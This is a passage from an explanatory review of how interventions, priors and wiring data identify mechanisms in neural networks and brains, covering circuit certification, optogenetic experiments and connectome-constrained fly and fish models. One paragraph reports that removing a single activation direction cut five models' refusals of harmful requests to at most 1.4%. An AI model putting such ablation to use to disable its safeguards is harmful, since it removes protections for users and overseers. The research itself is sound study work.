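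In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers who agree to treat neurons as the parts of a network can still disagree about what each neuron does. In the XOR network, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It can be read as "A or B" if both 1 and 2 count as active, or as "A and B" if only 2 does. Anyone who writes a short description of a neuron in a language model also has to choose which levels of activity to count.

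An explanation in terms of neurons may also be too long for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that larger models are sparser. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

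## What can interventions settle that observation cannot?

In the equation y = a·b·x, systems with the same product a·b respond identically to every x, but setting the intermediate value distinguishes them. Larger systems have noise and parts that nobody can record, so experimenters also need to know which interventions would distinguish the remaining explanations and how many trials this would take. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of such experiments in *Same behavior, different mechanism* and tested it on small networks with known mechanisms, then on language models.

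### Two networks with identical outputs

Their simplest example compares a recurrent network with a feedforward chain. The recurrent network has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later.

If no unit makes an error, the output always equals the input. After one step, unit 2 depends on the starting states of units 1, 3 and 4, unit 3 on those of units 1, 2 and 4, and unit 4 on those of units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 1 then combines these three results, so its own starting state is counted three times and each of the others twice. Counting a state twice doesn't change whether the total is odd or even, so the output depends only on unit 1's starting state, which is the input.

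In the chain, each unit copies the one before it. The input is again unit 1, and the output is unit 3's value two steps later, so this network also reproduces its input.

Both networks make random errors. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. Two errors cancel in both networks, so the fidelities of successive steps multiply. In the recurrent network, the units are right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, which gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The chain has two copying steps, each with a fidelity of 0.394, and 0.394² is also about 0.155. Both outputs therefore match the input about 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' starting states, so no number of input-output trials at this delay can distinguish the two networks.

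Recording unit 2 after one step distinguishes the recurrent network from the chain. If unit 1 starts on and units 3 and 4 start off, unit 2 comes on with probability 0.80 in the recurrent network and about 0.70 in the chain. If unit 3 also starts on, the probability falls to 0.20 in the recurrent network but stays the same in the chain. Even with a sensor that gave wrong readings in 10% of trials, recording one interior unit produced odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units produced the same odds after about four trials.

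Reading the output after one or three steps would also expose this particular chain. But He and colleagues prove that for any delay chosen in advance, every recurrent network of this kind has a feedforward equivalent with the same input-output behaviour. The feedforward network has a separate layer of units for each time step, so the equivalent of a four-unit recurrent network followed for two steps needs 12 units.

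### Two hidden units

In another example, the network has five units, and each responds in the same way to whether an odd or even number of the other four are on. An observer knows the starting state and records three units. The two hidden units affect the recorded ones only through whether exactly one of them is on, so an error in one hidden unit changes the result, but errors in both cancel. The recordings therefore determine only the product of the two hidden fidelities. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, because both products are 0.32. As with ab = 6, recording for longer does not help distinguish them.

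An experimenter can distinguish the two networks, which fit the observations equally well, by fixing hidden unit 4 for one step. This removes unit 4's errors in that step, so the next recorded states depend only on the fidelity of unit 5, which is 0.80 in one network and 0.64 in the other. But this difference changes the probability of any recorded outcome by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the experimenter still needs many trials.

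An intervention is not always necessary. If only one unit is hidden, the observer only has to wait for a second step after the start. Recordings contain no information about the hidden unit's fidelity until then, because its new state has not yet affected the other units.

### The minimum cost of a claim

He and colleagues study claims of the form "this quantity is greater than c", such as "the success rate of these components is above 90%". They define the **information distance** D* between the true mechanism θ and the mechanisms that would make the claim false:

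D*(θ) = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σ w_a·KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)].

Each action a specifies what to set and what to record in a trial, and w_a is the share of trials that use it. P_θ^a is the distribution of results under that action if the mechanism is θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the average evidence per trial for θ over a false alternative θ′. The minimum selects the alternative that is hardest to rule out (or, strictly, a limit of such alternatives), and the maximum selects the best mix of trials for ruling it out.

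If D* is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false produces the same data, or data as close to the same as one likes. A procedure that wrongly accepts false claims at most 5% of the time will then accept this true claim at most 5% of the time too, however long the experiment runs. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α)/D*

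trials, where α is the allowed error rate and the logarithm is natural. For α = 0.05, the odds against every false alternative must reach about 20 to 1, and log 20 is about 3. If each trial contributes 0.1 on average, this takes about 30 trials. If D* is 0.001, it takes about 3,000.

This minimum is hard to reach in practice. The researchers' basic test accepts a claim once the data are 20 times as probable under a fixed mixture of mechanisms as under the best-fitting mechanism that makes the claim false. Experimenters can check after every trial and stop as soon as the claim passes, without raising the error rate above 5%. The test approaches the minimum only when the allowed error rate, α, is extremely small. In one simulated example with α near 0.05, a version that used earlier results to select each trial needed about 4.7 times the minimum. At that ratio, a minimum of 30 trials would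 become about 140.

The guarantee also covers only the mechanisms the researchers allow for. If they wrongly assume that errors in different units are independent, a false claim can pass the test. In one comparison, the recording design that gave the most precise answers under the assumed model was also the worst at revealing that the model was wrong.

### Why a clear-cut claim can be expensive

The effort needed to settle a claim by intervention depends on how much the true mechanism differs from the closest alternative in which the claim is false. That difference may have little to do with the margin by which the claim holds. He and colleagues demonstrate this with integrated information, φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. They use it because it is hard to measure, and take no position on whether it is related to consciousness.

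To calculate φ, one considers many ways of cutting a network's connections and works out how much each cut weakens the network's influence on its own states. φ is the total loss of influence from the cut with the smallest loss per connection. In one network, two cuts each lose about 0.089 bits per connection, but one severs three connections, for a total of 0.27 bits, and the other severs ten, for a total of 0.89. A tiny change in one unit's reliability changes which cut has the smaller loss per connection, so φ can jump between 0.27 and 0.89 bits.

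Just on the high side of this jump, φ exceeds 0.5 by about 0.39 bits. But the nearest network where φ is not greater than 0.5 is almost identical, and hardly any experiment can distinguish the two. If h is the distance to the jump, D* is about 0.594·h². At h = 0.04, distinguishing them takes at least about 3,200 trials. At a distance 64 times smaller, it takes at least about 13 million, although the margin has barely changed.

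The same thing happens with circuits. In a study by He and colleagues, a set of components is sufficient if replacing its activations with those from another input (an interchange intervention) makes the network give that input's answer more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest sufficient set. Two language models in the study had a circuit size of two. The best pair of components succeeded 97.5% of the time in the first model and 90.5% in the second. Certifying that two components were enough took a median of 391 interventions in the first model and 72,728 in the second, because 90.5% is so close to the 90% threshold.

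### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Thirty recurrent networks with six hidden units learned to report, with perfect accuracy, whether the number of ones so far was odd after each digit of a binary sequence. With a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They also compared GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with five models of the same design that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the right answer is the name that has appeared once. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and the others needed two each.

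These numbers depend on the threshold. At a higher threshold of 95%, the five models that differed only in their seed no longer had circuits of the same size, and some needed three heads. One model's circuit size at this threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed. A different circuit size is therefore weak evidence of a different algorithm, because a network can also spread the same information over more heads.

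For larger models, nobody can try every set of heads on every prompt. The researchers searched seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters for promising sets, predicted how many interventions each claim would need, and recorded the claims before testing them on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In 89% of cases, the number used fell within the predicted range.

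The researchers registered only claims that already looked true in a pilot study, so the high success rate does not mean that most claims about circuits are true. A more informative comparison is with the common practice of testing all the candidates on one batch of prompts and accepting the claim if the best one passes the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The new test accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

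One example can show that a small set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out all the smaller sets. Ruling out all single heads took roughly a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between about 110,000 and 330,000. The researchers established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the circuit had two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion.

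Certifying that three heads are enough does not identify the whole mechanism, because it leaves open what each head computes, how the information reached it and whether other sets of heads would also work. The interventions replaced the heads' outputs only at the last word of the prompt, where a head may just pass on an answer computed by earlier parts of the model.

The same goes for the study's test of refusal. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, removing one direction from the internal activity cut refusals to at most 1.4%. Certifying that some direction had a large effect of this kind took no more than 200 trials per model. This result is useful for judging how easily someone could disable a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

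### Stimulating the motor cortex

Experimenters have far less control over brains, but they can disturb the activity and watch how it recovers. During reaching movements, activity in the motor cortex stays close to a few patterns. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, considered three explanations that fit these recordings:

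- **A reservoir** can generate a great variety of patterns, of which a simple reach uses only a few. A push in almost any direction should have complex, lasting effects.
- **Low-dimensional dynamics** mean that only a few combinations of neural activity influence what happens next. A push should have lasting effects only if it changes one of these combinations.
- **Path following** means that signals from elsewhere steer the activity along a fixed course. The effects of any push should fade quickly.

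The researchers first used optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light, to excite neurons in two monkeys for 200 milliseconds at a time. The light shifted their activity by more than the greatest distance between any two states during normal reaches. But the effect faded rapidly once the light went off, and the reaches did not change. This is strong evidence against a reservoir, at least of the kind the researchers simulated for comparison.

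A random push could not separate the other two explanations. If only K out of N directions of activity have lasting effects, a random push has on average about √(K/N) of its length in those directions. In the researchers' model of the cortex, K was 1% of N, so only about a tenth of the push's length would lie in them. The effects would therefore fade quickly even if the cortex generated its own low-dimensional dynamics.

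They therefore stimulated two other monkeys with electrical pulses, which altered the path of the hand in some sessions. The effects on neural activity were more complex and lasted longer, which counts against path following. The stimulation changed the reaches only to the extent that it changed activity in the few directions that mattered. But electrical pulses also excite axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, including distant ones, so some of the lasting response could come from other regions sending signals back.

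A linear model fitted only to normal activity reproduced the reaches well but wrongly predicted that the effects of the light would fade slowly. Activity in the model lasted in the directions in which normal activity varied most, much like in the students with false attractors in Qian and colleagues' simulations. Including the stimulation trials in the fit produced a non-normal mechanism with the right rapid decay. But this solution was fragile, and it predicted slow decay again when the researchers shuffled the strength of the stimulation among the neurons.

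In mice, neural activity ramps up before a planned lick to the left or right. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, this ramp could reflect movement along a continuous attractor, a gradual approach to a discrete attractor, or a discrete attractor that outside signals move. Optogenetic stimulation helped distinguish between these explanations. Afterward, activity either returned quickly to its earlier course or switched to the course for the opposite choice, without settling in between, which suggests a discrete attractor moved by outside signals.

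### Pushing activity along a proposed line attractor

Nair and colleagues suggested that the line attractor they found in the mouse hypothalamus might store how aggressive the animal is. To test whether the attractor exists, Vinograd and colleagues had to stimulate individual neurons, which requires holding the mouse's head still. A mouse in this position cannot fight, so they let it watch other mice fight, which produced similar activity in many of the same neurons.

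They fitted a model to this activity and identified neurons that contributed to the model's slow dimension (the proposed line) or to a faster one. After removing the other mice, they used light to stimulate five neurons at a time for two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

- Stimulating five "slow" neurons moved activity along the line. It fell back only partly before the next pulse, so the effects added up, but they stopped growing after the third pulse.
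- Stimulating five "fast" neurons pushed activity off the line, and it soon returned to about where it had been. If the researchers first moved the activity along the line, it returned to the new position.
- Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither group did not produce activity in either dimension.

Brief stimulation reproduced the slow activity without the fight, so it is very unlikely that this activity only reflected a slow outside signal, such as the sight of the fight. These results do not by themselves show that the neurons sustain one another's activity, because two unconnected units, one with slow decay and one with fast decay, could produce the same responses. Activity would build up over successive pulses in the first unit and fade quickly after each pulse in the second.

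Vinograd and colleagues checked for connections by stimulating single neurons and recording the others. Stimulating a slow neuron raised the activity of other slow neurons, even those more than 50 micrometres away, but had little effect on fast ones. About 36% of the slow-neuron pairs tested had a stronger link than any slow-to-fast pair. Mice with stronger links also had slower decay (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). This is good evidence that interactions between neurons contribute to the memory.

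The experiment leaves much of the mechanism unresolved. The measured influence may pass through unrecorded neurons, including some in other regions. Influence from one neuron to another also does not prove that signals return in a loop. In the researchers' simulations, only slow chemical signalling, with a time constant of around 20 seconds, produced memories that lasted long enough. Much of the persistence might therefore come from slow processes at each connection, with feedback extending it further. The memory also decays, so the researchers call it approximate and suggest it may be a leaky integrator.

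How fast activity rose during the fight was unrelated to the strength of the links, so outside input may drive the rise. Stimulation also didn't visibly change the restrained mice's behaviour, so the experiment tested how the activity persists but not whether it makes a mouse aggressive.

### What interventions add to a hidden-state model

These experiments compared a few candidate mechanisms. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, asked when interventions determine the dynamics of hidden variables in general. Their model is

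x(t+1) = m ⊙ g(x(t)) + B·u(t) + noise,

where x lists the hidden variables, g is the rule by which they change, u is the stimulation and B determines which variables it reaches. The recordings are a possibly noisy function of x. The mask m has a 0 for each variable that the stimulation reaches and a 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A stimulated variable therefore ignores its past completely and takes its value from the stimulation, apart from noise. This is called a hard intervention.

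Even without any stimulation, the data determine the hidden variables up to an affine map, provided that the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian and several other conditions hold. In other words, any two models that fit perfectly have hidden variables related by

x̂ = M·x + c,

where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant shift. An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the picture of the dynamics, but it cannot turn two stable states into one or a cycle into a resting point. It does leave open which variables the system really has and how they affect one another.

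For example, in the pairs of linear units from earlier sections, the connected pair's variables are the sum and difference of the unconnected pair's independent variables. Observation can't determine whether the true variables interact.

Suppose the experimenter now sets the first independent variable to a chosen value. That variable no longer depends on its past, while the second evolves as before. The sum and the difference both change, but both still depend on the past through the second variable. A hard intervention on the sum or the difference would remove that variable's dependence on the past, so the mixed description cannot reproduce the experiment with a hard intervention.

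Tolle and colleagues prove that interventions can also identify the hidden variables when the dynamics are nonlinear. For every pair of hidden variables, at least one experiment must intervene on exactly one of them. The variables are then determined except for their order, scale and zero points.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Apart from measurement noise, the recordings at any one moment must be enough to work out every hidden variable. Recording only the last unit of a feedforward chain does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule out the false attractors that arise there. The model must also be able to express the true dynamics. In one simulation, a linear model trained on interventions merged the true system's two stable states into one.

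Real stimulation may not be a hard intervention, because it often adds to a neuron's activity without cutting off its other inputs. In simulations, the method still worked to some extent with softer interventions.

The data also have to cover the states of interest. In the system with two stable states, the model recovered the hidden variables at near-chance accuracy without interventions and almost perfectly with about 600 interventions. Varying the strength of the stimulation helped more than varying its timing. Throughout, the model reconstructed the recordings almost perfectly, even when it had the hidden variables wrong. Its accuracy in predicting a whole trial from the starting state and the stimulation alone was a better guide to whether it had them right.

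A nonlinear model predicted one epilepsy patient's brain responses to electrical stimulation better than a linear model did. At a site the researchers had left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the real response, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. But that site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and nobody knows the true hidden variables, so the result doesn't show that the model found the right mechanism.

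### True effects with misleading explanations

An intervention can have a real effect that people misinterpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing some of the others stopped only one game.

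The transistors that only one game needed in order to start perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the other games happened not to use. The lesion experiment correctly shows that these transistors are necessary for that game to start, but someone who did not know how the chip works might mistake the game for their function and conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The 1,565 transistors without an effect are not necessarily useless, since the test covered only the start of three games.

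Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single operation, such as one kind of calculation. An experimenter could then see which operation fails. They also warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, which has noisy parts and can reorganise after damage.

Replacing a value can mislead in another way, by making a network use a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A small network shows how it works:

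h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries x to the output y. Unit h₁ contains x but has no effect on y, and h₂ could affect y but is zero for every input. Suppose an experimenter runs the network with x = 1 and replaces part of its activity with activity from a run with x = 3. Replacing h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. But methods such as distributed alignment search can also replace activity along a combination of units. Replacing the component along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally raises both by 1. The activities of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are then 2, 1 and 1, and the output is 3, the same as when the input is x = 3.

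This intervention would have perfect interchange accuracy for every pair of inputs, even though the chosen direction leaves out the only unit that normally carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion and report examples in language models.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the reported examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The two groups agree that the interventions change the output but disagree about when such a change is evidence of how the network normally works.

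In the small network, h₂ is never 1 without an intervention, so checking whether the new activity could occur naturally would expose the problem. The same check is useful in brains. The light in O'Shea and colleagues' experiment moved activity further than a normal reach does, so the response may partly reflect how the cortex handles unusual states. Vinograd and colleagues checked that the slow neurons they stimulated were about as active as when the mouse watched a fight. But those five neurons may never naturally fire together without the rest of the usual activity.

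## Which constraints and priors lead to the true mechanism?

Several mechanisms may still fit after every feasible intervention. Researchers then narrow the choice with a prior, such as a penalty on large weights, a wiring diagram, or an assumption that few parts interact. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a prior on the probability of a set of parameters θ:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) · P(θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last factor is the prior. If two settings of θ predict the data equally well, P(data | θ) is the same for both, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other, and more data of the same kind does not change this.

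A penalty can select a unique answer that is wrong. For y = a·b·x with ab = 6, a very weak penalty on a² + b² selects a = b = √6 ≈ 2.45 (or both equal to −√6). This pair has a penalty of 12, compared with 13 for a = 2 and b = 3. The penalty selects it whether the true values are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

Another common penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, may not select a unique solution. For the duplicate units whose output weights must add up to 5, every non-negative split, such as (5, 0) or (2, 3), has the same penalty of 5. The squared penalty, by contrast, selects (2.5, 2.5). The absolute-value penalty does rule out (105, −100), which has a penalty of 205.

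Even without a penalty, the starting values of a and b affect which solution training reaches. If gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a and b in very small steps, a² − b² never changes. Training that starts from a = 0.1 and b = 1 therefore ends near a = 2.35 and b = 2.55. Starting from a = 0 and b = 2.24 would lead to a = 2 and b = 3, but a modeller would have to know the answer to choose that start.

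### Known wiring, unknown cells

A connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, is a better-founded prior than a preference for small weights because it comes from a separate measurement. It often includes the number of synapses, or contact points, between two neurons. But it leaves out much about the neurons themselves, such as how strongly they respond to a given input (their gain).

Suppose the wiring shows that a neuron excites itself with a weight of 0.9, but the neuron's gain, which multiplies that weight, is unknown. With a gain of 0.5, its activity fades with a time constant of about 1.8τ, where τ is the time constant without feedback. With a gain of 1, the time constant is 10τ, and with a gain of 1.2, the activity grows without limit.

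In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out when recordings can fill this gap. They gave a teacher network and a student network the same connectome but different cell properties, then adjusted the student's cell properties until it reproduced recordings of some of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers had the wiring of real fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks head direction in adults.

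In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that the connectome alone often does not determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performs a specific task. Recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. The minimum number of recorded neurons depends on the dimensionality of the dynamics (roughly, how many independent patterns the activity combines), not on the network's size. Models fitted without the connectome could not predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

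A simplified example shows how a few recordings can be enough. Suppose each neuron's input is a mixture of two signals, κ₁ and κ₂, that the whole network generates, and the connectome gives the mixture for each neuron:

- neuron 1 receives κ₁ + κ₂
- neuron 2 receives κ₁ − κ₂
- neuron 3 receives 2κ₁ + κ₂.

If an experimenter measures inputs of 5 and 1 in the first two neurons, κ₁ must be 3 and κ₂ must be 2, so neuron 3 receives 8. Two recordings would also be enough for a thousand neurons that mix the same two signals. Without the connectome, the experimenter would not know how neuron 3 mixes the signals and could not predict its input.

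It also matters which neurons are recorded. If neuron 2 received 2κ₁ + 2κ₂, recording it would add no information to the recording of neuron 1. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar give a theory for estimating which neurons to record first. Their student networks predicted unrecorded activity "well above chance", a weaker result than recovering the whole mechanism. In the example, the two recordings don't determine neuron 3's gain, so a student network could have the right inputs but the wrong cell properties.

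### A fly's motion detectors

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fit a model using a real connectome and a task, without any recordings of neural activity. The model covers the fruit fly's motion-detection pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that between two given types, a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses.

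These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the network, with a small decoder, could estimate motion in video clips. The decoder received only the network's activity at one moment, so the fly model itself had to compare the present image with earlier ones.

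They trained 50 models and compared predictions from the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies. Many cells in this system respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones, but they got some details wrong, such as how Tm4 cells respond to a brief flash.

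The 50 models worked in different ways. T4c cells, which prefer upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in a third. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was only 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

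In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c, had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. An experimenter could discard this group by measuring T4c's preferred direction, and would then also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. One measurement can therefore resolve ambiguities about several cell types when they are wired together.

Lappalainen and colleagues also removed parts of the prior to see which predictions depended on them. Predicting whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening mainly required knowing which connections excite and which inhibit. Models with the full connectome but random cell and synapse properties still predicted this preference well, but predicted direction selectivity poorly. Predicting how selective T4 and T5 cells are for direction required training on the task and knowing the connections between individual cells.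 Predicting which direction they prefer also required synapse counts.

The assumption that cells of the same type are alike also mattered. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and likewise for T5, did not worsen the predictions. But merging all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as those of models with random properties.

The choice of task also relies on prior knowledge. The researchers trained the model to detect motion because decades of experiments had shown that these pathways do so. For a brain region whose function is unknown, training on the wrong task could lead to the wrong mechanism even with a perfect connectome.

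### Does the real wiring do better than a scrambled one?

Whether a model with the real connectome outperforms one with scrambled connections depends on the unmeasured cell properties. Researchers sometimes use this comparison to argue that wiring matters for a function. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested the comparison with the fly model of Lappalainen and colleagues. When both networks started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, the real network had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for a random one. When both started from the same random parameters, the difference disappeared.

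The real network's activity was still slightly lower. This difference also disappeared when Dhiman used a scrambled network in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. But the scrambling left at least two thirds of the connections as they were in the fly, because it made only 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections and each swap redirects two. Dhiman also compared the networks only after five and ten training steps, so the results don't show whether the wiring matters after full training.

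Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, used a control whose ability was known in advance. Rotating the spatial pattern of every connection by 180° gives a mirrored fly model that can do the same computation on rotated images. With the right decoder, its error is typically within 0.07 of the real network's. Liu compared it with a network in which shuffling had destroyed the spatial patterns:

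| Wiring | Error with parameters trained on the real wiring | Error after 20,000 further training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.33 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.60 |
| Spatially shuffled | 5.74 | 5.47 |

A network that always predicts no motion has an error of 5.77. The test therefore ranked a nearly perfect substitute for the real wiring below a damaged one, and further training did not correct the ranking. The borrowed parameters suited the real wiring, and the mirrored network needed a decoder that reversed directions.

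Choosing parameters because the real wiring works with them creates a similar bias. Suppose two equally good wirings each work in a random half of all parameter settings. If a modeller keeps only the settings in which the first wiring works, the first will work in all of them and the second in about half. Liu checked for this bias by labelling one scrambled network "real" and comparing it with others of the same kind. In one comparison using simulations of the fly's head-direction circuit, labelling alone produced an advantage of 0.18, while the true connectome's advantage was 0.42.

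Some effects of wiring remained after these checks. The head-direction circuit can hold a "bump" of activity whose position on a ring of neurons represents the fly's heading. The real wiring maintained the bump in darkness in 42% of 400 parameter settings, while two thoroughly rewired versions never did. Even when Liu chose the best parameters for each wiring separately, the real circuit scored 0.88 for memory and the rewired ones scored less than 0.29.

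Experimental constraints reversed a result about the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. Neurons called Kenyon cells represent the smell there, and they come in several subtypes. The real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons gave an accuracy 0.09 higher than a version with shuffled cell identities, even when Liu tuned each wiring separately. When Liu allowed only parameters that agree with what experiments suggest about one subtype's activity, the real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 lower than the shuffled version's.

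Imaging suggests that this subtype makes up about 44% of the Kenyon cells that respond to a smell. In simulations with a share near 44%, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 settings. Real flies do learn, so Liu concludes that the model is probably missing something, although the learning task may also differ too much from the imaging experiments. Tuning the model until it learned adequately had hidden this problem by selecting too small a share for the subtype.

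### A simulated fish with known connections

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, the zebrafish study, tested what wiring information adds when the true circuit is known. Its simulated fish has 36 recorded units in three groups. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, respond to motion, and their activity changes slowly. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine signals from the two eyes and have no memory of their own. The late pretectal units drive four command units that control swimming and turning.

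The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write and revise up to 500 programs that predict the next state of all 36 units from their current state, the visual input and whether the fish is swimming. They ran this search twice. The second time, the instructions described the three groups and listed which early units connect to which late ones, without the strengths or signs of the connections. The best programs from the two searches had these errors:

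| Error | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

To measure the connections, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each unit would alter every unit one step later, then found the error by comparing the results with the true circuit. The wiring information cut this error by a factor of 32.

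The program without wiring information mostly missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum. Instead, it relied on false recurrence, computing the late units' activity from their own group's previous activity. This predicts well because the late units usually change little in one step. Each step lasts only a millisecond, and the early units that drive them move at most 1% of the way towards their targets in that time.

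The search without wiring information also had a prior. It started from a program that predicted no change, and its best program calculated each unit's next value mainly by mixing the previous value with a target. Before training, the previous value made up about 95% of the mix. Training could have reduced that share to zero for the late units, as in the true circuit, but the finished program still had the false recurrence.

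The second search's 32-fold improvement is less impressive than it looks because its instructions supplied part of the mechanism. They specified that late units do not depend on their own past, so the search did not discover the absence of recurrence. They also specified which visual signal drives each early unit. The search still had to find which connections excite, which inhibit and how strong they are, and it recovered this pattern well.

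The program with the right connections also predicted familiar stimuli better, so the prior did not have to break a tie between equally good fits. The first search could have written the same program but did not find it. Wiring information therefore helped the search reach a solution that already fit the data better. The data were unusually good, with no measurement noise and no hidden units. In a real recording, noise could easily hide the difference between errors of 0.00005 and 0.00001.

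Programs that made good predictions for the new stimulus could still have the wrong connections. Among the 50 best programs from the first search, the median error on the new stimulus was about 0.008, far lower than the top program's 0.14. But their median error in the connections was 7.58, compared with 0.34 for the 50 best from the second search.

In a separate test, the researchers ran the true equations without the visual input. Activity in the simulated circuit then decayed to rest, and the predictions were less accurate than a prediction of no change. A modeller who left out the input and chose the most accurate model would have rejected the true mechanism.

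### Predicting the effect of light on neurons

Knowing what kinds of neurons a circuit contains can help even without a full connectome. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to recordings and tested them on optogenetic experiments left out of the fitting. Generic recurrent networks predicted the results poorly. Networks with spiking neurons and a realistic arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory connections predicted them better in both simulated data and mouse recordings, although only some of the biological features helped.

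Restricting the signs of the duplicate units' output weights does not determine the weights, but it rules out the most misleading predictions about removing a unit. If both units are excitatory, neither output weight can be negative, which excludes settings such as (105, −100). Removing one unit can then leave the output unchanged, reduce it or eliminate it, but cannot increase or reverse it.

### What theorems about hidden variables require

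Many researchers have no wiring diagram and rely on general assumptions about the hidden variables, for instance that they vary independently. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this assumption. It treats the recordings x as a mixture of independent hidden sources s:

x = f(s).

If f is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the recordings determine the sources except for their order and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures, because infinitely many sets of independent sources can produce the same recordings.

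If the values of two independent Gaussian sources with a variance of 1 are plotted as points, they form a round cloud. Rotating each point about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussian variables, but each one mixes both original sources. Even unlimited data would not reveal which pair is the original. The same problem arises with other continuous distributions, because a nonlinear function can first turn each source into a Gaussian one.

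Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to assign a separate hidden variable to each factor of variation in a set of images, such as an object's colour or size. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings often affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

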